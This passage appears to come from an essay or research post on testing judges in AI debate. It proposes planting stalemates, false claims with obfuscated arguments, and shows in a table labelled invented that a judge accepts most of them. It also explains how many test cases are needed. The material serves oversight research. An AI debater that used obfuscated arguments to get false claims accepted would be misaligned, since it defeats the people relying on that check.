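Suppose one judge knows the answer to 60 questions out of 100 and guesses on the other 40. Another is confident in all 100 answers but gets 20 wrong. Both score about 80%. If they could refer cases, the first could refer the 40 questions it was unsure about and make no mistakes, while the second would refer none and still make 20. Whether a default verdict would work depends on which kind of judge is applying it, and a forced-choice test can't distinguish them.

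Some systems allow a third answer. The AI adjudicator in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) can rule for the challenge, rule for the reply or call the dispute unresolved. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), a panel of AI judges votes on each disputed claim, and if the panel is split, people decide. If they can't resolve it either, the benchmark drops the case. Dropping these cases avoids scoring models on uncertain answers, but a test of a default verdict needs to keep them.

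### A test with three verdicts

A developer could test judges in the following way:

1. **Collect claims with known answers.** Code is convenient because thorough tests, which the judge doesn't see, can establish whether a change is safe.
2. **Plant stalemates.** Some false claims should come with obfuscated arguments. Some true claims should come with fragile arguments in which every step is correct. The two kinds should be similar in length and style.
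3. **Check that the debates stall.** Strong critics should search the obfuscated arguments for the flaw, and the developer should move any argument whose flaw they find into the ordinary group.
4. **Record a probability, then a verdict.** The judge says how likely the claim is to be true, then accepts, rejects or refers it.
5. **Vary what shouldn't matter.** Different judges should see the same debate with the speaking order reversed, with wordier arguments, or under a different default verdict.

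The developer should label the stalemates before the judges see them. If the label depended on the judge's own confidence, an overconfident judge would appear to have very few stalemates to handle.

Recording both a probability and a verdict shows whether a judge missed the uncertainty or misapplied the rule. At the earlier referral cost of 0.5, the engineer should refer any billing change given a probability between 50% and 99.5%. A judge who gives a false claim a probability of 70% and accepts it has noticed the uncertainty but broken the rule. A program that applies the limits to the judge's probability would fix that. If the judge instead gives the claim 99.8%, the judge has missed the uncertainty, and the program would accept the claim too.

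The developer can also use the probabilities to check calibration, meaning whether claims that the judge calls 90% likely are true about 90% of the time. The developer should check the stalemates separately, because good calibration on many easy debates can hide bad calibration on a few hard ones. The calibration check should be repeated if claims outside the test are true much more or less often than those in it.

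Judges also need a reason to use the third verdict, referral. If a right answer earns $0.50 and a referral earns nothing, guessing at random earns $0.25 on average. The payments should reflect the costs of each error and of a referral, or judges will guess when the rules tell them to refer.

### An invented result

The numbers in this table are invented. They show how a judge might handle 200 debates, 30 of them planted stalemates:

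| Type of claim | Debates | Accepted | Rejected | Referred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, true | 85 | 83 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary, false | 85 | 1 | 83 | 1 |
| Stalemate, true but fragile | 15 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Stalemate, false and obfuscated | 15 | 9 | 3 | 3 |

The judge decided 192 debates and got 179 (93%) right. But nine of the ten false claims it accepted came from stalemates. It accepted about 1% of ordinary false claims but 60% of obfuscated ones.

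| | Ordinary debates | Stalemates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False acceptances, as a share of false claims | 1.2% | 60% |
| False rejections, as a share of true claims | 1.2% | 13% |
| Referrals, as a share of all claims | 1.2% | 20% |
| Youden's J | 0.96 | 0.07 |

In the stalemates, the judge accepted true claims only slightly more often than false ones, so it had almost no ability to tell them apart. It still referred just six of the 30.

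If the judge had rejected all 30 stalemates by default, it would have made 181 correct decisions instead of 179. False acceptances would have fallen from ten to one, and false rejections would have risen from three to 16. At the billing example's costs of 99 for a false acceptance and 1 for a false rejection, the total cost of these errors would have fallen from 993 to 115, an improvement that a developer who looked only at accuracy would almost entirely miss.

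### How many false claims to test

Testing a judge on 15 obfuscated claims is enough to reveal one that accepts 60% of them, but 15 is far too few to show that a judge is safe. A judge that accepted none of the 15 could still plausibly accept as many as 18% of such claims in the long run.

Suppose the developer wants 95% confidence that the judge accepts fewer than 1% of false claims. If the rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no false acceptances in *n* independent trials would be 0.99^*n*. This falls below 5% at *n* = 299, so the developer needs to test the judge on about 300 false claims and see no errors. If the judge makes one error, the number rises to 473. True claims don't count towards these totals.

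The limit applies only to the type of claim tested. To say that the judge accepts fewer than 1% of obfuscated false claims, the developer needs about 300 obfuscated false claims. At the proportions in the invented table, the developer would need 2,000 false claims in total to get that many, so it is easier to plant extra stalemates and adjust the overall figures afterwards. For example, if 5% of the false claims in real use were obfuscated, the judge in the table would accept about 4% of all false claims.

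The claims also have to be different. Liu and colleagues collected 369 judgements, but on only four stories. Showing one obfuscated argument to 300 people would show how persuasive that argument is, not how judges handle obfuscated arguments in general. At the study's base pay of $4.50 per person for a 15-minute task, 300 judgements would cost $1,350, although judging a realistic code change would take much longer. Writing 300 different arguments with flaws that strong critics can't find would probably be harder than paying the judges.

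A good result applies to the debaters in the test. After further training, the developer should repeat it with new claims.
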